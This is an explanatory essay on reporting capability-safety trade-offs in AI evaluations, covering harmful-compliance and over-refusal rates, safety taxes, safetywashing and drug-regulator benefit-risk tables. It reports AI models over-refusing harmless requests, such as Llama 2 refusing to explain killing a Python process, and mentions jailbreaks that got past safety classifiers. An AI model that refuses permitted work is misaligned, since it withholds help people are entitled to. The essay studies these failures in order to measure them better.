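# How AI evaluations should report trade-offs between capability and safety

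## What a capability-safety trade-off is

A capability-safety trade-off occurs when one change to an AI system makes it both more useful and more harmful, or both less harmful and less useful. Anthropic made such a change in June 2026, when it trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

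The announcement gives a number for the benefit, but says only that interruptions will become more common. A programmer can't tell whether that means one extra request in a thousand or one in ten. The 99% covers attempts with just one known technique, which Anthropic says gave access only to routine defensive security work. Readers therefore can't work out how many harmless requests the new filter interrupts for each dangerous one it stops.

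### The basic terms

*Capability* means how well a system does the tasks people give it, on a stated test. A *safety measure* is the measured rate or severity of one particular harm or unwanted behaviour. Reports need to name that harm or behaviour every time, because a system can improve on one safety measure while getting worse on another. These measures are also indirect. In an explainer on safety evaluations, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that evaluators check whether a model gives information relevant to a biological attack, or shortens the time a person needs to plan one, rather than carrying out an attack.

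Two common measures are the *harmful compliance* rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a system answers with harmful content, and the *over-refusal* rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that an outside partner had measured a harmful compliance rate of zero for single requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompting tricks for getting around a model's protections).

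The two rates have different denominators. The same launch post reported that the protections trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, which is a share of all sessions and so is neither rate. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and its filter stops 18 of the harmful requests and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. If the model answers everything that gets through, harmful compliance is 2 in 20, or 10%, and over-refusal is 49 in 980, or 5%. The filter triggers on 67 of the 1,000 requests, or 6.7%, and a reader can't calculate either of the other rates from that figure alone.

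A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to reduce harm, such as safety training, a filter, or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). The filters in this case are classifiers, small AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Evaluators have to choose whether to count this "fallback" as a refusal, and their report has to state that choice.

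The *configuration* is the exact system tested: the model version, system prompt, safeguards, tools and reasoning effort, meaning how much computation the model may use to think before it answers. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some safeguards lifted for approved organisations. Because their configurations differ, a result for one may not hold for the other.

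Computer security has an older version of this rule. *SoK* (2026), a study of product evaluations under the Common Criteria security standard, stresses that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration and gives no information about the next version. A product can even be certified when no one has examined its most-used features. AI test results should be read just as narrowly, and users can't always tell which configuration they have. Some of Fable 5's original safeguards made it less capable for people building frontier AI models, and those users were not notified. Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

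The last term is *baseline*, the configuration against which a report measures a gain or loss. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the undefended model already refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. Adding a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised the number to 39, so the safeguard itself added 31 percentage points. The priming prompt blocked no harmful requests. On OR-Bench, a different set of harmless prompts, the same safeguard produced a refusal rate of 86%, so to interpret an over-refusal rate, readers also need to know which prompts were used. Reports should measure benefits against the baseline too, because a filter otherwise gets credit for stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) concludes that proper accounting makes published safety numbers smaller.

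### Three situations under one name

People use "trade-off" for three different situations, and the evidence a reader should ask for differs between them.

A gain in capability can also increase the risk of harm. The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained it for this task, yet it outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers cannot remove this risk from the model without losing the gain, because both come from the same ability.

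A reader in this situation needs to compare the old and new models on the same capability test and the same named harm. Knowing what a malicious user could already do also helps. When Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. If that is right, very little of that particular harm was new.

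A safeguard can reduce a system's capability, slow it down or make it more expensive to run, even if the underlying model stays the same. The *safety tax* is the capability lost when a developer adds a safeguard to an otherwise unchanged system. Safeguards can also cause over-refusal, where the system refuses harmless requests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, notes that content filters complicate a system and may slow it down. Despite these drawbacks, the added protection can be modest. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) tested two ready-made filters. Both added computation, and one sharply increased refusals on a test of harmless prompts, but an automated attack still succeeded more than half the time against each.

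To judge the trade-off, a reader needs results for the same model on the same tasks with and without the safeguard, together with the reduction in harm. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that outside testers of Fable 5 could not make this comparison because Mythos 5, the unfiltered version, was not public. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 17.6% of those where its safeguards had diverted work to Opus 4.8. This gap of about five points may not reflect capability lost to the safeguards, because the filter decided which tasks fell into which group and the diverted ones may have been harder.

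Some systems have an adjustable trade-off. A typical filter scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, without making the filter any better at distinguishing them. Anthropic describes its own setting as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Readers need to know the share of harmful requests allowed and the share of harmless requests blocked, both at the chosen threshold and at those the developer rejected.

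A more lenient safeguard can be mistaken for a more accurate one. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that it passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes the drop to a retrained filter that better distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones. That may well be true, but a more lenient filter would also have produced fewer fallbacks. Comparing the share of harmful requests that the old and new filters miss would separate the two explanations. The announcement doesn't give those figures and says only that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and risky research content.

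### How two accurate chapters can leave out the exchange

Developers usually report capability and safety in different places. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), for example, has one section on performance and efficiency and another on safety and alignment. This separation becomes a problem when the capability and safety results come from different configurations.

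Suppose a laboratory tests a model with its filter off, and the model solves 80% of a set of tasks and answers 12% of harmful requests. With the filter on, it solves 71% and answers 2%. The laboratory then reports 80% in its capability chapter and 2% in its safety chapter. Both figures are correct, but no user can have both because they come from different filter settings. Neither chapter reports the trade-off, which is that turning the filter on reduces capability by 9 percentage points and harmful compliance by 10.

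Something close to this happened with Fable 5's science scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18%, the second-best result, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56%, which ranked 94th, when refusals counted as failures. A report could correctly give the higher score in its capability chapter and state in its safety chapter that the safeguards stop nearly all biology questions. Only an alert reader would infer that about 38 points of the science score came from Opus 4.8.

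Averages also hide the trade-off. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in counting lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone who writes ordinary software could reasonably ignore that difference, but a biologist would find the product close to unusable in their field.

The remedy is mostly to provide context, which reports tend to omit. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems and found that they gave contextual details inconsistently, even when they came from the same organisation.

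### Three ideas for comparing options

The first step in comparing several configurations is to identify any that are dominated. One configuration is *dominated* by another if it is no better on any measure and worse on at least one, so nobody who cares only about those measures has a reason to choose it. The *Pareto front* is the set of configurations that no other tested configuration dominates. Within this set, a configuration that is better than another on one measure is worse on at least one other.

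An *operating point* is the setting, such as a filter's threshold, at which someone runs a system with an adjustable trade-off. Two companies can use the same filter at different operating points and give their users very different experiences.

A *combined score*, or scalarized score, merges several measures into one number using a formula or weights. A *weight* sets how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten capability tests into its Intelligence Index. A developer can also include harmful compliance and over-refusal in a combined score, but the weights then reflect a judgement about how bad each harm is.

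### Who reads the results, and what they must decide

A researcher wants to know whether a new method beats existing ones and is worth building on. To judge that, they need a fair baseline and enough detail about the configuration to rerun the test.

Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own products or operations, have to decide whether a given configuration suits their own requests, and an average over everyone else's may be of little use to them. Bianco (2026) takes this perspective in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of the security company Cisco Talos, and argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams while they are responding to an attack. A hospital or a chemistry teacher might have a similar complaint about a different filter.

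Regulators decide whether a system may go on sale, to whom and under what conditions. In the Fable 5 case, the US government imposed export controls three days after launch because of one report of a bypass, and lifted them on 30 June. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong. Harm rates under deliberate attack and comparisons with models that anyone can already obtain matter a great deal for such decisions. But a regulator who sees only those figures will tend to favour the strictest filter, because other people suffer the effects of over-refusal.

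Members of the public decide whether to use a system and how far to trust it. They also judge whether companies are taking acceptable risks on their behalf. Few of them will read a table of forty measures. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that presents the same record differently to different types of reader. *EvalCards* (2025), an unrelated proposal, calls for studies of whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. That seems the right test for any format, even one that its designers find clear.

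All four groups depend on the same sequence of work. The first step is to check that a trade-off exists, since a gain and a loss that appear together may have separate causes. The next steps are to choose the comparison and fill in a table of effects, following the example of drug regulators, who set out benefits and risks side by side. After that come the uncertainty in each figure and an account of who bears the loss. The results are then solid enough to plot as a Pareto front and to use in choosing an operating point, which is also disclosed. Combined scores come late because they discard detail that the earlier steps record. The last step is the decision to release, with its reasons.

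## Checking that there is a trade-off

A new version of an AI system usually differs from the old one in several ways. Suppose a developer adds a filter and also shortens the time the model may spend reasoning. The new version answers fewer harmful requests and solves fewer mathematics problems. The filter may explain the first change and the shorter reasoning time the second. If so, the developer could keep the filter and restore the reasoning time, and the system would solve as many problems as before while still answering fewer harmful requests.

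To show that a gain and a loss belong together, an evaluator has to change one thing in one system and measure both quantities before and after. The rest of the configuration stays fixed, and so do the test questions, the harmful requests and the method of scoring. The safety tax is then a simple difference:

*safety tax = capability before the safeguard − capability after the safeguard*

If a model solves 75% of its tasks before the change and 70% after it, the tax is 5 percentage points. If it solves 77% afterwards, the tax is −2 points, which means capability rose. Reports should give both scores and the difference, next to the reduction in harm.

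### Safety training of reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, used this design on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version used SafeChain, a dataset in which a long chain of thought comes before the refusal. Another used DirectRefusal, in which the chain of thought is short and always the same. They then measured accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and harmful compliance on 1,000 questions that the model had not seen.

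| Configuration | Average accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain reduced harmful compliance by 29.6 points, with a safety tax (loss of capability) of 7.1 points. DirectRefusal reduced harmful compliance by 59.6 points, about twice as much, but its safety tax was 30.9 points, more than four times as large.

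The top row matters because the result depends on the baseline. Reasoning training had already raised accuracy by 22.6 points and harmful compliance by 43.7. Compared with the original model, the whole process, ending with SafeChain, added 15.6 points of accuracy and 14.1 points of harmful compliance. That comparison is correct, but it doesn't measure the safety tax, because it covers two rounds of training.

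Safety training can reduce capability without making a model safer. On LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain training lowered accuracy on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful compliance rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues present this model as following the same general pattern, but both measures got worse, so this result doesn't show a trade-off.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

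These experiments show that the training caused the loss, but not that refusing harmful requests requires it, since 1,000 examples can change how a model writes as well as what it refuses. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by changing the wording of the safety examples while keeping their content. Before training the model, they had it rewrite each chain of thought and refusal in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original text.

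The starting model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered this average by 39.3 points, to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples lowered it by 9.1 points, to 48.7%. Roughly three quarters of the original drop therefore came from the wording of the examples.

Training on the rewritten examples instead of the originals lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 98.8% to 91.2%. With STAR-1, a different set of safety examples, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points of capability lost in safety training.

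*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the training procedure instead. At each step, the method calculates one adjustment to the model that would improve its handling of harmful requests and another that would improve its reasoning. We can picture each adjustment as an arrow. If the safety arrow points partly against the reasoning arrow, the method removes the opposing part. With a reasoning arrow of (0, 1), for example, a safety arrow of (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact just for very small steps.

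On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average capability score fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while the average score on tests of harmful requests rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Capability rose slightly on two other models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax so that it can't fall below zero, which would hide such gains. The plain difference in capability scores is therefore the better figure to report.

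However, much of the loss seems to have shifted to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model's headline scores on harmful requests match those of a version that refuses 47.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced over-refusal to 22.3%, but the average share of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%. A safety tax close to zero can therefore accompany severe over-refusal, and a report that gives only the tax would miss this safeguard's main drawback.

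### Agents that fall on one line

Agents act through tools such as email or medical records and can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request, so refusal is only part of the problem. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied four open models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. An AI grader gives each attempt one score from 0 to 3 for avoiding risky actions, which Plaut calls safety, and another for helpfulness.

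In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, one agent guessed 1,500 mg and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After the training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut trained the models for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other in both orders, and for both at once. The changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a single downward-sloping line, with R² = 0.77. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Training for both at once also gave a result near this line. Plaut found no clear Pareto improvement, meaning a version that dominates the model it started from.

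The order of training mattered too. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived later training for helpfulness, whereas gains in helpfulness almost disappeared after later training for safety.

This is better evidence of a trade-off than a single before-and-after pair, because the same relation appears under several kinds of training. The scoring did not force the trade-off. The two scores were almost unrelated across the recorded attempts Plaut used for training (R² = 0.01), and an agent that looks up missing information before acting can score 3 on both. The training didn't produce that behaviour, and nobody yet knows why. Plaut used one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models, and had far less data for the joint training than for the other kinds, so the line may reflect the limits of that training method more than the limits of agents.

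### Why comparisons across models disagree

Most readers never see an experiment like these and instead try to infer a trade-off from the scores of many different models. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, made such comparisons possible on a large scale. It has about 80,000 harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones and a much smaller set of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues reported that models that rejected more toxic prompts generally also rejected more harmless ones.

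Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether this holds. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,768 harmful and 684 harmless prompts, all newly generated. Models that responded safely to more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

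Five of the 24 models are from the Qwen 3.5 family, and all five give very few harmful answers but over-refuse a lot. Models from the same family aren't independent evidence. These five don't explain the result, though, because the rank correlation is still about 0.78 among the 14 models whose scores appear in the main part of the paper, and only one of those is a Qwen 3.5 model.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models on four existing sets of prompts, including OR-Bench. It found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032) and called the two failures "effectively orthogonal". A trade-off would produce a clearly negative correlation.

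This conclusion depends heavily on one model. One can reproduce the −0.032 from the published OR-Bench rates by leaving out the model that acted as judge. Also leaving out Airavata-7B, which does badly on both measures, changes the figure to about −0.40. Ranking all 21 models, as Deniz and colleagues would, gives about −0.31. With so few models, either figure could be due to chance, but both point towards a trade-off.

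Some disagreement remains, and the studies differ in several ways that could explain it:

- **Models.** Deniz and colleagues included leading commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open models, among them older ones such as Llama 2 and several small regional ones.
- **Prompts.** SSP-Bench favours prompts on which models disagree, which spreads out their scores. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, five of the 21 models had a harmful compliance rate of exactly zero, so nothing separates them. Sets of harmless prompts can also measure different things. Scores on XSTest, an older set, showed no significant relation to over-refusal on SSP-Bench.
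- **Judges.** The studies used different AI models to label the answers, and the two judges in the audit agreed far less about harmful answers than about refusals.

Even a perfect match on all three would not show whether a trade-off exists within a given model, because a correlation across models mixes two effects. As with filters, making a model stricter reduces one failure but increases the other, while making it better at distinguishing requests can reduce both.

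Consider three invented models, each with a lenient and a strict setting. The figures are over-refusal followed by harmful compliance.

| Model | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 12% | 8%, 4% |
| B | 6%, 20% | 14%, 10% |
| C | 12%, 30% | 24%, 16% |

Every model has a trade-off, since its strict setting reduces harmful compliance and increases over-refusal. But if all three developers ship the lenient setting, the model that refuses the most harmless requests also answers the most harmful ones. Anyone comparing the shipped models would see the reverse of a trade-off, because A is better than C at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

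Extra refusals can also look like part of a trade-off when they aren't. Suppose model D refuses 2% of harmless requests and answers 20% of harmful ones, while model E refuses 10% and answers 5%. Most of E's over-refusal may come from a crude reaction to certain words. In a real example from Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which just means stopping a computer program. If E's developer fixes this reaction, and over-refusal falls to 3% while harmful compliance stays at 5%, the extra refusals weren't making the model safer.

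Deniz and colleagues suggest that current training objectives can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a correlation across models. Such a correlation is a good reason to test for a trade-off within a single model, but a poor substitute for that test. Some of their own results also count against the claim. Claude 4.5 responded safely to 93.2% of the harmful prompts and answered 96.8% of the harmless ones, while Phi-4 did worse on both, at 86.7% and 89.2%.

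### When a safety gain is a capability gain

A reader can also make the opposite error of believing that a model has become both more capable and safer, when the safety benchmark mostly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. This sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, became each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety benchmark, with safety scores set so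 that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
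| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so TruthfulQA is at least as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability test is. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. The negative figure in the last row means that more capable models knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon, so an average of these benchmarks could rise while a serious risk grew.

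Suppose that among earlier models, each extra point of capability came with 0.7 points on TruthfulQA. A new model gains 10 points of capability and 7 on TruthfulQA. Its developer can truthfully say that it repeats fewer misconceptions, and users benefit whatever the cause. But the capability gain predicts the whole increase, so the increase is no evidence that a new safety technique worked. If the TruthfulQA score had risen by 12, the 5 points above the predicted 7 would need a separate explanation.

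These correlations also come from comparing different models, so a high one is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove where a particular gain came from. Holding the model fixed helps here too. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence is justified, has a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy across language models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate the quality of the confidence estimates when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

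They doubt that researchers will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular, and would prefer benchmarks on which greater capability alone can't raise the score. They also ask anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. This is a small request, and a laboratory could do the same for the benchmarks in its own reports. It would have to repeat the calculation for new generations of models, since a benchmark that once measured something distinct from capability can later measure mostly capability.

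A benchmark that has a low correlation with capability can still be a bad one, for example because it combines tests that don't belong together. Deniz and colleagues examined an existing safety ranking that averaged nine tests, seven of refusing harmful requests and two of whether the output contained harmful language. The average had almost no correlation with how the models ranked on the paper's new harmful prompts (−0.016 on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation). With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation was 0.670.

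*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found more basic weaknesses. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most (89%) used fixed sets of test data, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which give a trivial harm the same weight as a grave one. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

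A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. They multiplied these rates by how common each kind of request was in a collection of real conversations, and got about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful ones per 100,000 queries. A safeguard that lowered either failure rate by one percentage point would look equally effective on the benchmark, but on these figures it would stop nearly three times as many answers if it worked on hateful requests rather than self-harm requests.

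## How drug regulators set out benefits and risks

Nearly every useful drug harms some of the people who take it, so regulators have long had to decide whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. Over the past twenty years, they have developed standard ways of recording those decisions. The two most useful for AI are a short framework from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a table from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union.

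### The American framework

US law lets the FDA approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2023) explains that because all drugs can have adverse effects, showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. Calling a drug "safe" is therefore a judgement about a trade-off. If an AI report uses "safe" to describe a measured harm rate, readers may mistake the measurement for that kind of judgement.

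*Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission* (Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff, 2026) traces the framework to 2007, when the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, recommended that the FDA develop a systematic approach to weighing risks and benefits. In 2012 Congress legally required the agency to "implement a structured risk-benefit assessment framework in the new drug approval process", and added that the criteria for approving a drug would stay the same. The duty therefore concerns how the FDA organises and explains its decisions.

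The framework has four rows and two columns, followed by an overall conclusion. Typical contents look like this:

| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Who has the disease, how it develops and what it does to their lives | How serious the need for treatment is |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and which patients they fail | How much of that need remains |
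| Benefit | What the trials found, and their weaknesses | Whether the effect matters to patients |
| Risk and risk management | Which harms occurred, how often, and whether they were reversible | Whether warnings or other measures can make the risk acceptable |

Eggers and colleagues explain that the columns separate scientific facts from value judgements. With this layout, two readers can see when they agree on all the facts in the middle column but disagree about the judgements in the right-hand column.

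The first two rows don't describe the new drug, but they can determine the outcome. In 2020 the FDA reconsidered montelukast, which treats both asthma and allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies), because of reports of psychiatric side effects. The agency added its strongest type of warning to the label and narrowed the approved use for rhinitis, which is less serious than asthma and has more alternative treatments.

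Risk management can also change whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Thalidomide causes severe malformations when women take it during pregnancy, but it returned to the market with a new use, treating multiple myeloma, a life-threatening cancer. CIOMS's *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a report by an international council of medical organisations, suggests that the drug's risks may be acceptable for these patients if a strict programme prevents pregnancies.

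### The European steps

EMA began its own project in 2009 by asking how national agencies assessed drugs. Interviews with 55 staff showed that they meant quite different things by "benefit" and especially by "risk" (EMA, *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report*, 2011). The project team therefore recommended plainer headings: favourable effects, unfavourable effects and the uncertainties about each. EMA adopted them that autumn.

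For the reasoning as a whole, the team adapted a general guide to decisions known as PrOACT-URL, after the initials of its eight parts. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) sets them out for drugs:

1. *Problem.* Assessors describe the drug, the disease and the patients, and state who has to decide what.
2. *Objectives.* They state the aim and choose the favourable and unfavourable effects that will count, with a definition and a scale for each.
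3. *Alternatives.* They list the options, such as two doses, a placebo and an existing drug. For a drug already on sale, the options include doing nothing, restricting its use and suspending it.
4. *Consequences.* They record how every option performs on every effect. This is the effects table.
5. *Trade-offs.* They judge whether the favourable effects outweigh the unfavourable ones, and give their reasons.
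6. *Uncertainty.* They consider how far biased data, unrepresentative trials or harms that nobody has yet observed weaken that judgement.
7. *Risk tolerance.* They state how much risk the decision maker will accept for this drug and why, for instance because patients have no other treatment.
8. *Linked decisions.* They check the decision against similar ones in the past and consider what precedent it sets.

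Assessors weigh benefits against risks at step 5, then revise that judgment at step 6 to account for uncertainty. A reader who sees both versions can tell how much of the final judgment comes from the measured effects and how much from uncertainty about them. Readers can't separate the two when they are told only that an AI model's risks are acceptable.

*Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* points out that a formal comparison may be unnecessary if a new drug has more benefits and fewer risks than the old one. The old drug is then dominated, and step 5 needs only one sentence.

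Step 8 has no common counterpart in AI reports, though it would be easy to add. Suppose a laboratory accepted 5 points of extra over-refusal last year to cut one kind of harmful compliance by 2 points. This year it rejects a filter that would achieve the same cut with 3 points of extra over-refusal. The laboratory may have a good reason, such as more users in the affected field, and it should give that reason.

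### The effects table, column by column

The example below concerns vandetanib (sold as Caprelsa), a drug for thyroid cancer that surgeons can't remove. The table draws on EMA's published assessment, but the agency's 2012 report labels the table hypothetical, so the figures illustrate the method and are not a guide to treatment. The definitions here are shortened.

| Effect | Definition | Best | Worst | Unit | Placebo | Vandetanib, 300 mg |
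|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Favourable* | | | | | | |
| Progression or death | Rate relative to placebo (hazard ratio) | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 0.46 |
| Progression-free survival | Median time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies | 60 | 0 | months | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| Tumour response | Tumours shrink by at least 30% | 100 | 0 | % | 13 | 45 |
| *Unfavourable* | | | | | | |
| Severe diarrhoea | At least seven more stools a day than before, or serious complications | 0 | 100 | % | 2.0 | 10.8 |
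| Severe heart-rhythm events | QTc interval above 0.50 seconds, or life-threatening signs | 0 | 100 | % | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Severe infections | Needs intravenous drugs or a procedure, or threatens life | 0 | 100 | % | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The first column lists only effects that could appreciably change the balance of benefits and risks. Choosing them takes clinical judgement, and EMA advises assessors to start with too many and drop those that turn out not to matter.

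Readers need the table's definitions to interpret its numbers. The QTc interval measures how long the heart takes to reset between beats, and a long one can lead to a fatal rhythm. The QTc row includes patients with a long interval who were not in immediate danger, so 13.4% is not the share who nearly died. The definition for the infections row covers only severe infections, but 36.4% seems very high for patients on a placebo, so the figures may include milder ones.

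"Best" and "worst" mark the range of results one could realistically expect. EMA compares this to a household thermometer, whose short scale makes small changes visible. In a second hypothetical table, for the lupus drug belimumab, the scale for allergic reactions runs from 0% to 2%. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% covers 15% of that range but would be hard to see on a scale from 0% to 100%. Assessors can also use the ranges in weighted models, where they compare the importance of moving from worst to best on each scale.

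Each option then gets its own column, and two doses of one drug count as two options. In the belimumab table, disease activity improved in 41% of patients on placebo, 48% on the low dose and 53% on the high dose. An AI filter tested at three thresholds could similarly have three columns.

A last column, which the table above leaves out to save space, lists the remaining uncertainties. The uncertainty listed for vandetanib's harms is that follow-up was short compared with how long patients need the drug, so more serious heart problems could still appear. The uncertainty listed for its benefits is that the trial included very few patients whose tumours definitely lacked a mutation in the RET gene.

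The format can also include harms that nobody has counted. The belimumab table has a row for the drug's potential to cause tumours and rare infections. The scores in this row are opinions, so their unit is listed as "judgement". On a scale where 100 is best, the placebo scores 100, the low dose 90 and the high dose 0. An AI laboratory could report a feared but unobserved harm, such as help with a biological weapon, in the same way. That seems better than omitting the harm or presenting a guess as a measurement.

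### Patients treated per extra event

Percentages from different rows are hard to compare at a glance, so doctors often convert them. The *number needed to treat* is how many patients must take a drug for one more of them to benefit than would have done otherwise. The *number needed to harm* is the same calculation for an adverse event:

*patients treated per extra event = 100 ÷ difference in percentage points*

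| Event | Difference between drug and placebo | Patients treated per extra event |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour response | 32 points | about 3 |
| Severe infection | 13.4 points | about 7 |
| Severe heart-rhythm event | 12.4 points | about 8 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 8.8 points | about 11 |

Doctors who gave vandetanib to 100 such patients could expect 32 more tumour responses than with a placebo, but also about 13 more infections, 12 more heart-rhythm events and 9 more cases of severe diarrhoea. This summary is much easier to understand than the original table, but it leaves out a lot.

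*Benefit-risk assessment in the context of health technology assessment* notes that each number addresses only the benefit or only the risk. The calculation also doesn't account for how much each event matters. A tumour response means the tumour shrank, which may or may not lengthen the patient's life, and the table has no row for overall survival. Simple counts can mislead. In 2019 the FDA considered ticagrelor, a drug that stops blood clots from forming, for people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. On a first assessment the drug seemed to cause more harmful events, such as major bleeding, than it prevented. According to Eggers and colleagues, the reviewers then judged how serious each kind of event was and re-examined some of the uncertainties, which led to a more confident decision to approve it.

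The calculation also does not adjust for time. Patients on vandetanib went longer before their cancer progressed. If they also stayed on treatment longer, side effects had more time to appear, and part of the difference in harm is a result of the drug delaying progression.

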